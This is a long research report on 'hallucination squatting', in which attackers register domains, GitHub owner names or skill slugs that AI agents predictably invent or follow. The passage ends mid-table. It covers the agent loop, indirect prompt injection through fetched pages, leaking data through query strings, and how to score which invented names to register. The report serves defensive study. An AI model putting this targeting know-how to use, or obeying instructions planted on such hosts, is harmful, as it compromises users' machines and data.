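# Hallucination squatting: how AI agents that fetch web addresses can be led to hosts an attacker controls

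## How an AI agent gets from a request to a web page

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web fetcher or a command line, that it can call without a person carrying out each step. Programmers use agents to look up documentation and to download and install code, and each of these jobs starts with an address. If the agent gets the address wrong, usually little happens because nothing is there. In hallucination squatting, however, someone has registered an address or name that AI systems are likely to produce or follow by mistake, in order to receive their requests.

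### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to read the documentation of library X and set up the library, but gives no address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the cycle its agent software follows. The software sends the model the request, along with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model's reply may be plain text for the user, or it may contain a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its input. Here the first tool call would probably name the web fetcher and supply an address, such as https://docs.example.com/install.

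The model can't open that address itself, so an ordinary program reads the tool call, connects to docs.example.com, downloads the page and adds its text to the context, which is all the text the model receives as input. Then the program runs the model again on this longer context. If the page lists an installation command, the model's second reply will probably be a tool call to run it on the command line. The program adds the command's output to the context too. If the output is an error message, the third reply might be a tool call to fetch a troubleshooting page. The loop stops when the model writes a reply without a tool call. In Anthropic's examples, the loop takes two or three passes to answer a question about which files are in a folder, and dozens of tool calls to rework a login module and its tests.

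GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the company's Copilot agent as working the same way, with the model receiving the full history on every pass, including all earlier tool calls and their results. A page from the first fetch can therefore still affect a command that the agent runs ten steps later. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts a large documentation page at about 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The programmer's request is perhaps fifteen tokens, so after such a fetch most of the text the model is working from comes from whoever runs the host.

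Anthropic's agent software lets a developer block a tool, require a person's approval to use it, or run their own check before each call. The developer can also approve a tool in advance, in which case its fetches go through without anyone looking at the addresses. The agent continues after a failed fetch. The error message goes into the context like any other result, and the next pass may produce a different address.

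### Where the address comes from

If the user didn't supply docs.example.com, the model either wrote it into the tool call from memory or copied it there from something already in the context, such as a list of search results.

When a model writes an address from memory, it generates the address one token at a time from patterns in the text it learned from, without looking anything up. That text probably contained the real address of an old and popular library many times, but nothing about a library that appeared last month. The model can still write a plausible address for the new library, which people in the field call a hallucination. Users unintentionally make this more likely. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that people remember a project's name but not its owner, so they give a coding assistant only the name and leave it to fill in the rest.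 Whether it does so correctly depends on what the model has stored, whether the assistant checks, and how the user phrased the request.

Chance comes into it as well. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting known as the sampling temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With scores s and temperature T, the probability of token i is

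p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Say the model is about to write the first part of a host, and the candidates "docs", "www" and "api" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At a temperature of zero the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time. A low temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable, which is no help if the top-scoring token is wrong: the same wrong address then comes out again and again.

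A search is the better start because a search engine returns addresses of pages it has found. But the model may not call the search tool, and the results can give little information. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) reports that Anthropic's coding agent keeps only each result's title and address. It discards the date of the last update, and reading the page takes a separate fetch. The model therefore has to choose among the results based on little more than their titles and addresses.

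Some fetch tools can't open addresses that the model supplies only from memory. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4.6 models, the company's fetch tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a search result, an earlier fetch or the output of certain other tools. This rule seriously restricts the use of made-up addresses, but it covers only that tool, and an agent with a command line has other ways to reach the network. The rule also allows the agent to open a wrong address if it appears on a page the agent has already fetched.

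Agents get many addresses from documents, including llms.txt files, which are written for this purpose. An llms.txt file is a Markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and links) that a website publishes to tell language models which of its pages matter. In the format described in Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2* (2024), it consists of a title, a short summary and lists of links, each with an optional note. The file sits at the top of a site or of any section of it, and Howard expects agents to consult it first and then follow the links they need. Those links may lead off the site; his sample file, for a Python library, links to GitHub for some details. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) notes that llms.txt does not grant or block access, unlike the similarly named robots.txt, in which sites tell crawlers which pages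 to leave alone. By the largest count the analysis cites, nearly all llms.txt files go unread.

### The parts of a web address

Different people control different parts of an address, so it matters which part is wrong. In https://docs.example.com/install/linux?version=2, "https" means the software should use an encrypted connection. The rest has the following parts, using the terms from web.dev, a reference site for web developers.

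| Part | In this address | Who can create it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | docs.example.com | The holder of example.com |
| Subdomain | docs | The holder of example.com |
| Registrable domain | example.com | Whoever registers it first |
| Path | /install/linux | Whoever runs the website at that host |
| Query string | version=2 | Whoever writes the address |

An invented path on a genuine host is mostly harmless. The request reaches the real website, which replies with "404 Not Found". An invented subdomain of a genuine domain normally doesn't lead to any host, because only the holder of example.com can create a host such as manual.example.com. An invented registrable domain is more dangerous because an attacker may be able to buy it.

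The registrable domain is at the right end of a host, but software sometimes checks from the left. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, an entry on a security flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, describes a check that compared only the beginning of an address with a list of trusted sites. The host modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com would have passed because it starts with a trusted name, although it belongs to whoever holds example.com. The agent could then have sent requests there without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

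The number of parts to read from the right varies. Under "com" the registrable domain has two parts, as in example.com, but under "com.au" it has three, as in example.com.au. No formula gives the number because each registry sets its own policy, so the Public Suffix List records those policies. The list also includes endings that belong to companies, such as github.io, under which users of GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, publish their own websites. So example.github.io and another.github.io can have unrelated owners, and neither site represents GitHub.

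### Registering a domain

*DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024), the internet engineers' glossary, distinguishes the parties to a registration. The registry runs an ending such as "com" and keeps the record of who has which name. The registrar is the company that sells names to the public. The registrant is the customer, called the holder here. *The Domain Name Registration Process* (ICANN, 2023) counts more than two thousand registrars accredited by ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, and many of them also sell through resellers. For most endings, the buyer pays a modest fee and gives contact details, and nobody asks what connection the buyer has with the product that the name suggests.

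The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns host names into the numerical addresses of machines. The agent's software has to consult it before connecting to a host. If the name isn't there, the software gets the error code NXDOMAIN, which means that the name does not exist, and the fetch fails. This outcome is safe only until someone registers the name and sets up a server. After that, the same request returns a page, and nothing in the address shows the change.

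NXDOMAIN doesn't always mean that a domain is free to register. The code also comes back for a missing subdomain of a domain that somebody holds, and a stranger can't register that subdomain. A name can also exist without having a website. Hoffman and Fujiwara list a separate outcome for this, NODATA, where the name is valid but has no record of the requested type. To find out whether a domain is free, one has to check the registration records through WHOIS or its replacement, RDAP.

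A domain can also change hands after it expires. According to krowdev's *Domain Registration*, a personal site and so not the strongest authority, a holder who forgets to renew typically has a grace period of up to 45 days in which the domain may keep working. The domain then stops working for a 30-day redemption period, during which the holder can still recover it for a penalty fee. For the next five days nobody can register it, and after that it goes to the first person who does. An old manual that links to the domain will still link to it under the new holder.

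### Names on GitHub and in skill marketplaces

Platforms hand out names in much the same way, often for free. On GitHub, a project's short identifier, or slug, has the form owner/repository, where the owner is an account name and the repository is a folder of code under that account. Spira and colleagues give the example of kavishdevar/librepods, a program that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. Nobody could guess the owner name from the repository name. Anyone can open an account under an unused name, and only the account holder can add repositories under it. The owner name therefore works like a registrable domain, and the repository name is more like a path.

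Skills work similarly. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends an agent, built around a text file named SKILL.md. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, held more than 56,000 skills when Spira and colleagues studied it. Each skill has a display name for people to read, such as "Skill Vetter", and a slug for software to use, such as skill-vetter. Several skills can share a display name, but each slug is unique, so an agent given a display name has to work out the slug. Agents can also install skills without a marketplace. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a harmless test in which a public GitHub repository with a SKILL.md file and a published release was enough for an agent to find and install the skill.

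### What happens once the agent connects

An encrypted connection can still lead to the wrong host. When the agent's software opens an https connection, the server has to present a certificate, a digitally signed statement that it is entitled to answer for the host in the address. The organisations that issue certificates generally check only that the applicant controls that host, for instance by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the server. Someone who has registered an invented domain does control it, so they pass the check legitimately and get a valid certificate. The certificate proves that the agent has reached the host named in the address, but not that the user had that host in mind.

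The agent then has a stranger's text in its context. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because the user's request and the attacker's page both reach the model as text in a single context, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

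OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that fetching a page sends the site the full address, and that sites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who can get an agent to put private data into the query string, the part after the question mark, can later read that data in the log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background. Many legitimate sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to an address that starts with a trusted host can still end up at a different site.

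Even without a trick of this kind, whoever runs the wrong host can learn something from the request itself. A request for /install/linux?version=2 reveals roughly what the agent is setting up, and if the agent attached an access key for the genuine service, the host receives that too. The model can check the page for signs of trouble only after the reply arrives, when this information has already been sent.

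## What counts as hallucination squatting

An AI agent can go to a wrong address without giving an attacker any opening. Hallucination squatting works only when all of the following are true:

1. The agent settles on an address other than the one its user needed.
2. An attacker can predict that address.
3. An outsider can register it.
4. The agent uses it without checking who holds it.
5. The request or the reply can do harm.

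"Address" here includes the names of repositories and skills, because agents use those to find things to download.

### Why all five conditions are necessary

If the agent gets the address right, it reaches the genuine site, not the one the attacker registered. This is the normal outcome for famous projects. Spira and colleagues found that models almost always gave the correct GitHub owner for well-known repositories created before 2019.

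An attacker has to register an address before the agent requests it, so a mistake is useful to the attacker only if it can be predicted. For one repository, some models tested by Spira and colleagues gave the same wrong name in over 90% of runs, while others gave as many as 91 different names. Some wrong names are predictable but can't be registered. For example, models sometimes wrote a placeholder in place of the account name, such as the word "owner" in angle brackets, which GitHub doesn't accept as an account name.

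The agent has to check who holds an address as well as whether it works, because an address also works when an attacker has set up a server there. *Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a newly registered domain has no history, so lists of known malicious sites don't help at first. A web search often helps. When the coding agent Cursor CLI searched before downloading a repository, it usually found the right owner, so a squatted name would rarely have misled it.

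An agent that reaches a squatted address is safe if nothing harmful is there. Spira and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. They registered the wrong skill names on ClawHub and put copies of the genuine skills behind them, so anyone who came by accident got a working skill. But sending data to a squatted address can do harm before any reply comes back. Unit 42 gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant where to send automatic notifications about a software deployment. If the assistant invents an address and the developer uses it, every notification, including any secrets in it, goes to whoever has registered the domain.

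A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. If N users ask for something, the number harmed through one registered address is about

N × p × u × d,

where p is the share of requests in which the agent settles on that particular address, u is the share of those in which it goes there unchecked, and d is the share of such visits that do harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask their agents for a new library, and p is 30%, u is 50% and d is 40%. One registration then harms about 600 of them. If the agents made just as many mistakes but spread them evenly over 90 addresses, one registration would harm about 7. And if no outsider can register the address, the number is zero whatever the other values are.

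### Where the wrong address comes from

If a user mistypes an address, the agent goes where a browser would have gone. But even when a user correctly types the display name of a skill on ClawHub, the assistant may turn it into the wrong slug. Spira and colleagues saw assistants drop the word "skill" from the names of skills. They suspect this happens because ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads on every installation request, repeats the word so often that models seem to treat it as padding.

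Search results can mislead an agent too. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes how Perplexity, an AI search engine, put an imitation of the Wells Fargo bank's site at the top when asked where to log in. That page already existed, so the model hadn't invented it. A search can also miss the right result. When Spira and colleagues searched ClawHub in English for three skills with Chinese documentation, none appeared in the top ten results, so an assistant that installs the top result would have installed something else.

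An agent can also get a bad address from a document it reads. Authors mistype links, and anyone who follows those links goes to the wrong address. *Hyperlink Hijacking*, a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Exploiting Mistyped URLs* (2024), examined this problem for human readers. A correct link can also become unsafe when its domain expires. In a 2021 case that did not involve AI, described in *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024), hackers registered the expired domain of a defunct add-on for the website software WordPress and used it to inject malicious code.

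Finally, the model may write an outdated or invented address from memory.

The attacker's server can receive the same request in all these cases, but the defence depends on where the address came from. For example, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses already in the conversation, a rule that helps only against addresses from the model's memory.

### Hard cases

Most of the difficult cases depend on whether an outsider can register the address. An invented path on the vendor's real host or an invented subdomain of the vendor's domain normally doesn't count. These harmless inventions seem to be the majority. Unit 42 sorted 809,455 invented addresses that led nowhere and found that the model had made up the path in 49.7%, the subdomain in 39.5% and the whole domain in 10.8%.

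Those percentages are rough at best. Unit 42 used DNS to find the dead addresses, and DNS lookups don't involve paths, so a wrong path alone can't make a lookup fail. The article's figures also conflict, because it lists about 87,600 addresses in the group with a wholly invented domain but some 250,000 domains that an attacker could register.

The rule about paths and subdomains also has exceptions, because many people share some hosts and domains. The imitation of Wells Fargo was at a path on a host that belongs to Google, whose Google Sites service lets anyone publish a page. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found 539 addresses on that service where a button led to a phishing site elsewhere. Tunnelling services raise the same problem with subdomains. They give a program on a developer's computer a temporary public address, and a stranger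 may be able to claim the old subdomain once the developer has finished with it.

Sometimes a model invents an owner name that belongs to a real person with no connection to the project. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, between 34% and 64% of the wrong GitHub names, depending on the model, had an owner of this kind. An attacker can't register that account. If the account has no repository of the requested name, the download fails. If it has one, the user gets the wrong code without warning. This is an accident, and it becomes an attack only if the account holder puts something harmful there to exploit the mistake.

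Domains need the same distinction. Rashid asked models in the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, and their answers included 97 domains. Rashid classed 28 of these as open to takeover because they were unregistered, parked or inactive. But a parked domain, which shows only a holding page, already belongs to someone, so an attacker would have to buy it or wait for its registration to lapse. Another five domains belonged to unrelated businesses that had presumably done nothing wrong.

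Poisoning a model's sources to teach it an address is not hallucination squatting. Rashid reports on a fake programming interface for Solana, a blockchain, that attackers promoted with tutorials, forum posts and dozens of GitHub repositories, apparently so that coding assistants would pick it up. These attackers chose the address and then spread it, whereas a squatter works out which mistake models or agents already make and registers the address it leads to.

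### The narrow sense and the broad sense

A vendor's own documentation may link to a domain that nobody has registered. An agent that follows the link uses the address as written, so the model has hallucinated nothing. An attacker can still find the domain in the documentation, register it and wait for agents to visit. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who registered a handful of unclaimed names from such documentation and received connections from machines where coding agents had installed their harmless test packages.

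In the narrow sense, hallucination squatting involves only addresses that a model invents. The broad sense covers any unclaimed address that agents follow, whoever made the mistake. This stretches the word "hallucination", but the attacker does the same thing in both cases, and the agent fails to check in the same way. From here on, this report uses the term in the broad sense and adds "in the narrow sense" for cases where a model invented the address.

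### Typosquatting and slopsquatting

Typosquatting, which is much older than AI agents, means registering names that people are likely to type by mistake. Slopsquatting applies the idea to software packages, which are reusable code that programmers download by name. Models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious packages under those names.

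| | Who makes the mistake | What the attacker registers | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person typing | A misspelling of a real name | The person who typed it |
| Slopsquatting | A model writing code | A package name | The programmer who installs the package, and perhaps users of the finished program |
| Hallucination squatting, narrow sense | A model choosing an address | A domain, account or skill name | The agent's user |
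| Hallucination squatting, broad sense | A model, a user, a search engine or the author of a document | Any unclaimed name that agents follow | The agent's user |

Invented names are often harder to recognise than misspellings. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), the main study of the subject, found that 38% of invented package names resembled real ones (cited in Nesbitt, 2025, *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*). A program that looks for names close to real ones would therefore miss most of the others. Some of the invented names were valid packages in another programming language, so checking whether a name exists somewhere isn't enough.

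Spira and colleagues distinguish their attack from slopsquatting by its target. In slopsquatting, they argue, an invented package compromises the program the model is helping to write, whereas their attack takes over the agent while it is working. This distinction holds in the older setting, where a person copies code out of a chat window and installs the packages, but it holds less well for an agent with a command line, which may install the package itself. The malicious code then runs on the user's machine during the same task, and the main remaining difference is where the attacker registered the name.

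A borderline case involves a company's internal package whose name nobody has registered publicly. If a model learned the name from leaked code and suggests it to one of the company's own programmers, the suggestion is correct. The installation software may still install an attacker's public package of the same name, for instance because it has a higher version number. This substitution is called dependency confusion, and Nesbitt notes that in 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan published an account of using it to get into more than 35 large companies. Combining it with AI suggestions is speculative, and Nesbitt knows of no real attack of this kind. If an agent installed the package, the attack would count as hallucination squatting only in the broad sense, because the model would have remembered the name correctly.

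### Where the names come from

The idea predates its current names. The security researcher Bar Lanyado found in June 2023 that models often recommended packages that didn't exist, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. He later published a harmless package under one such name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, as Simon Willison's Weblog reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The download count doesn't show how many people, if any, had followed a model's advice.

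The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt recalls talking with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation about how package registries' records of failed requests show which nonexistent packages people try to install. Larson suggested the word and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Three months later, Rashid described the same weakness in web domains but didn't name it.

"Phantom" has had several meanings. The Conversation's *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat* uses "phantom domains" for domains that programmers link to by mistake and that nobody has ever bought. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for packages that models invent. When Unit 42 introduced "phantom squatting" on 30 June 2026, it defined a phantom domain as one that a model has hallucinated and that an attacker has exploited or could exploit. Unit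 42's term covers only the narrow sense, but it applies whether a person or an agent follows the address.

The phrase "AI hallucination squatting" had appeared by March 2026 in InstaTunnel's *AI Hallucination Squatting* (2026). InstaTunnel sells tunnelling services, and its main example is an expired tunnel address in a project's documentation, which the model did not invent. The article is useful evidence of how people used the phrase, but it is weak on facts. It recommends the company's own product as the remedy and misreports Spracklen and colleagues' sample as 756,000 pieces of code instead of 576,000.

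In July 2026 Spira and colleagues introduced "adversarial hallucination squatting", or HalluSquatting. Their definition requires the attacker to put instructions for the model behind the invented name, so it excludes a host that only collects what agents send it. They tested the attack on GitHub repositories and ClawHub skills, but they say an attacker might also imitate websites, AI models, and products on Amazon and eBay.

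## Why models invent the same addresses repeatedly

When a model has to write an address it never learned, it writes one that fits the patterns it learned. Those patterns don't change between runs, so the model often produces the same wrong address again. Researchers first measured this with software package names, because a registry's list shows whether a name is real.

### Invented package names

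For *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming tasks. Some were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Only about 7% of the output contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task would need. This gave them 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of those (19.7%) weren't in the registries' lists from January 2024. That percentage is a share of the package names, not of the code samples. The commercial models invented 5.2% of their names and the open-source models 21.7%.

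To see whether the mistakes were random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A name that a model gives 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of appearing in all ten runs. For that chance to reach 50%, the model must give the name about 93% of the time. A name that appears in all ten runs is therefore probably the model's usual answer to that prompt.

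The results with other sampling settings fit this. Higher temperatures made the models invent more names, but when the researchers discarded unlikely tokens, the rate rose slightly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that always taking the top-scoring token lowered the rate for Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%, averaged over eight models.

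Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the Python names were within two edits of a real name, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and almost half were at least six edits away. Packages that had disappeared from the registry accounted for 0.17%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models in the earlier study. The one open model, from DeepSeek, was no worse than the others. The comparison with the earlier study is approximate because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages. The old tasks may also have been in the new models' training data, which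 would make the new rates misleadingly low.

An invented name usually comes from only one model. *We Have a Package for You!* reports this for 81% of invented names, and Churilov found that all five models had invented only 104 of 2,282 names. But those 104 names account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). Churilov suggests that models invent the same names because models from different companies learn from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages by informal names, and because models extend naming conventions to cases where they don't hold.

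Later studies cover the programming languages Rust (*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, 2026) and Go (*Secure or Suspect?*, 2025). In Go, a package's name is itself a web address. More than half of the github.com addresses that the models wrote for Go packages didn't exist, because the host was real but the part after it was wrong.

### How a model fills the gap

Suppose a user asks for the command to clone (download a copy of) a GitHub repository called example-tool but doesn't say who owns it. The model has to write an owner between "github.com/" and "/example-tool". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the term "arbitrary facts" for facts, like the owner's name, that a model can't work out from anything else it knows. Models seldom get an arbitrary fact wrong if it appears often in the training data, as Einstein's birthday does.

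If the model hasn't learned the owner, it can still guess from conventions. Many well-known projects have an owner with the same name as the project, as in django/django. Large companies own many repositories, so a company's account is a reasonable guess for a new one. Tutorials use "username" as a placeholder for the reader's own. Each convention produces a plausible address regardless of who owns example-tool.

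Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a certain rate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that about 30% of the statements it rates as 30% likely are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* relates the rate of invention to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The relation is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of seeing something new. If 1,000 observations include 200 facts that appeared only once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new fact is about 20%. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for facts absent from its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from other plausible candidates, so some of that probability goes to false ones.

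This argument is about how often a model invents something. Whether it invents the same thing each time depends on how far one convention outweighs the others for a particular name, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Text in the context can also change which pattern a model follows. Spira and colleagues asked six newer chat models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of GPT-5.4, for a command to install a ClawHub skill. When ClawHub's installation guide wasn't in the context, none gave the shortened name that assistants had produced with the guide. Some made other mistakes, such as inventing a package or a folder in Anthropic's GitHub account. The researchers conclude that the shortened name comes from the guide.

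### Invented repository owners

The main evidence on invented addresses comes from the same researchers. They asked six models to "print a shell command to clone" each of 15 repositories, giving only the repository's name. The models had no search tool or other agent components, so they had to answer from memory. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and five dated from 2013 to 2018. The researchers queried each model 100 times per repository, for a total of 9,000 queries. The prompts didn't trick the models into writing about something fictional, so the invented addresses are "natural" rather than "induced" hallucinations, in the terms Krishna and colleagues use for packages.

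| Model | Wrong owner, recent repositories | Wrong owner, old repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

For the recent repositories, 53 of the 60 pairs never produced the right owner in 100 attempts. The models also hardly ever declined to answer, and only 0.2% of the responses about these repositories contained no usable address.

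The wrong owners followed three patterns. In 40 of the 60 pairs, the model at least sometimes used the project's name as the owner. Such names made up 46% to 47% of those from the GPT models, 15% to 38% from the Gemini models and 10% to 16% from the Claude models. This pattern is the most useful to an attacker, who can work out the name without testing any model. In the ranking by Spira and colleagues, this kind of name came first for six of the ten repositories, but somebody already had the account for one of the six. They therefore overstate the pattern's reach when they say that an attacker who used it for every trending project would catch requests from all the models.

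The model often named a real account that had nothing to do with the project. For four of the recent repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 most often named the account of its maker, Anthropic, doing so in 30% to 100% of runs.

In the remaining pattern, the model wrote a placeholder such as "username". Five of the six models did this, in up to 12% of responses. This mistake is the least dangerous because a person can see that something is missing, and an agent that runs the command will normally get an error.

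Of the 6,000 answers about recent repositories, 27% contained a name that an attacker could have registered immediately. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the repository.

### Is it because the repositories are new?

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap between old and recent repositories to the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. They report that a model got a recent repository right only if the repository existed before that model's cutoff. This makes sense, since a model can't learn a repository's owner from training data that doesn't include it.

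But the date can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the right owner for two repositories created in January and February 2025, so its training data must have reached at least that far (unless it guessed right 200 times). Yet it named the right owner of librepods, which dates from September 2024, in only about 2% of runs. The training data also has to mention a project, probably many times.

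The choice of old repositories makes this harder to judge. Each had more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The experiment included no old, obscure projects, and models may do badly on those too.

Recency had a much smaller effect for packages. In *We Have a Package for You!*, models invented names about 10% more often for topics that had been popular in the past year. This was a weaker test than using repositories created after the cutoff, because a package that is popular this year may be much older.

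### Why concentration matters more than the error rate

Suppose 1,000 people ask each of three models for the same repository, and an attacker has registered the most common wrong name for each model:

- Model A is always wrong, and its answers are spread evenly over 91 names, the most that any model gave for one repository. The attacker gets about 11 requests.
- Model B is always wrong, and always in the same way. The attacker gets all 1,000.
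- Model C is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are all the same. The attacker gets 200.

Model C makes a fifth as many mistakes as Model A but sends the attacker 18 times as many requests. Real answers aren't spread so evenly, so an attacker would get somewhat more requests from Model A than in this example. Still, the error rate alone is a poor measure of how many requests an attacker gets by registering one address.

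In the experiment by Spira and colleagues, one name made up more than half of the answers in 26 of the 60 recent pairs, and at least 90% in 12 of them. These counts include correct answers. The dominant name was the right one in four of the 26 pairs, and in four others it belonged to Anthropic's account. The paper's tables show at least nine pairs where the dominant name was wrong and free to register, all involving GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

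An attacker usually doesn't know which model a victim uses, so a name that several models produce is worth more. The researchers scored each name c by averaging its share of the answers over all M models:

S(c) = (1/M) × Σ p(m, c),

where p(m, c) is the share of model m's answers that gave the name c. If one of six models always gives a name and the other five never do, the name scores about 17%. By the researchers' estimate, registering the top-scoring name would catch between 9% and 35% of the wrong answers for a repository, and registering the top five would catch between 24% and 84%.

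The models shared conventions more often than exact names. Out of 1,616 distinct names, only 18 that an attacker could register came from more than one model. But for two of the repositories, all six models produced the same registrable name. For librepods, four of the six gave the same wrong name in 76% to 87% of runs.

### Whether the problem can be fixed

An article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, says that no technique has eliminated hallucination in any deployed model, which may well be true. The article also calls the invention of web domains "an intrinsic architectural problem", but the persistence of hallucination doesn't mean that a model has to invent an address whenever it doesn't know one.

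The theorem by Kalai and Vempala doesn't show this either. It applies to calibrated models that have had only their initial training, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that further training may reduce hallucination. The theorem also gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that occur more than once in its training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model invented less after researchers made it less calibrated, so that it put more of its probability on facts it had learned well.

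Models can also leave a question unanswered. GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code in 31.5% of Churilov's tests. Of the packages it mentioned, 5.0% were invented, the highest rate of the five models. But because it answered less often, only 2.2% of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest share of the five.

Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell their invented packages from real ones with more than 75% accuracy. The researchers tried several remedies on DeepSeek's model, which invented 16.1% of its packages. Asking it to check its own answers lowered this to 13.0%, and giving it a list of relevant real packages lowered it to 12.2%. Further training on correct examples lowered it to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) claims in its subtitle to eliminate invented packages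 by monitoring the model while it writes.

Searching the web also makes models invent fewer addresses, as it did for Cursor CLI, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses that ten models and research agents cited as sources. Nearly all of these could search the web, yet between 3% and 13% of the addresses appeared to be invented. The highest rate came from a Gemini agent that searches many times before it writes a report. The researchers suspect that such agents combine the addresses of pages they have found into new ones that look right.

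Those percentages depend on what counts as invented. Rao and colleagues counted an address if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. The archive has gaps, so some of these addresses may once have been real. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar test, calls such addresses likely inventions. The percentages also cover whole addresses, so a wrong path on a genuine site counts the same as an invented domain. Unit 42 tested invented domains separately.

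When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken citations fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool was little help to GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, which kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

Checking that a name exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered it. Churilov found that real packages had been published under 25 of the 2,282 invented package names within about six months. At least one contained malware. Most of the others were ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect, so it isn't clear how many were attacks.

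## Invented web domains and who has registered them

Attackers have registered web domains that models invent, as they have with packages, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Most of it comes from *Phantom Squatting*, a study in which Unit 42 collected invented domains for 913 brands, watched for registrations and found several phishing sites. The study shows that models and criminals sometimes come up with the same names, but not that the criminals got them from a model or that a model sent anyone to the sites.

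### How Unit 42 collected the domains

A program first gathered information about each brand's products, portals and developer pages so that its prompts would mention real services. It then wrote prompts meant to make a model invent an address, exploiting models' tendencies to accept false premises and to fill out a story with confident but fictitious details. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 685,339 prompts, or about 750 per brand. One was a request for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace.

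The researchers gave these prompts to two small, cheap models from different families. They don't name the models but say that one came out in April 2025 and the other in June 2025. They used three temperatures and ignored answers without an address. This produced about 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 37.28% didn't resolve, meaning DNS couldn't match the host to a machine.

| Condition | Addresses that didn't resolve |
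|---|---|
| Model from April 2025 | 44.6% |
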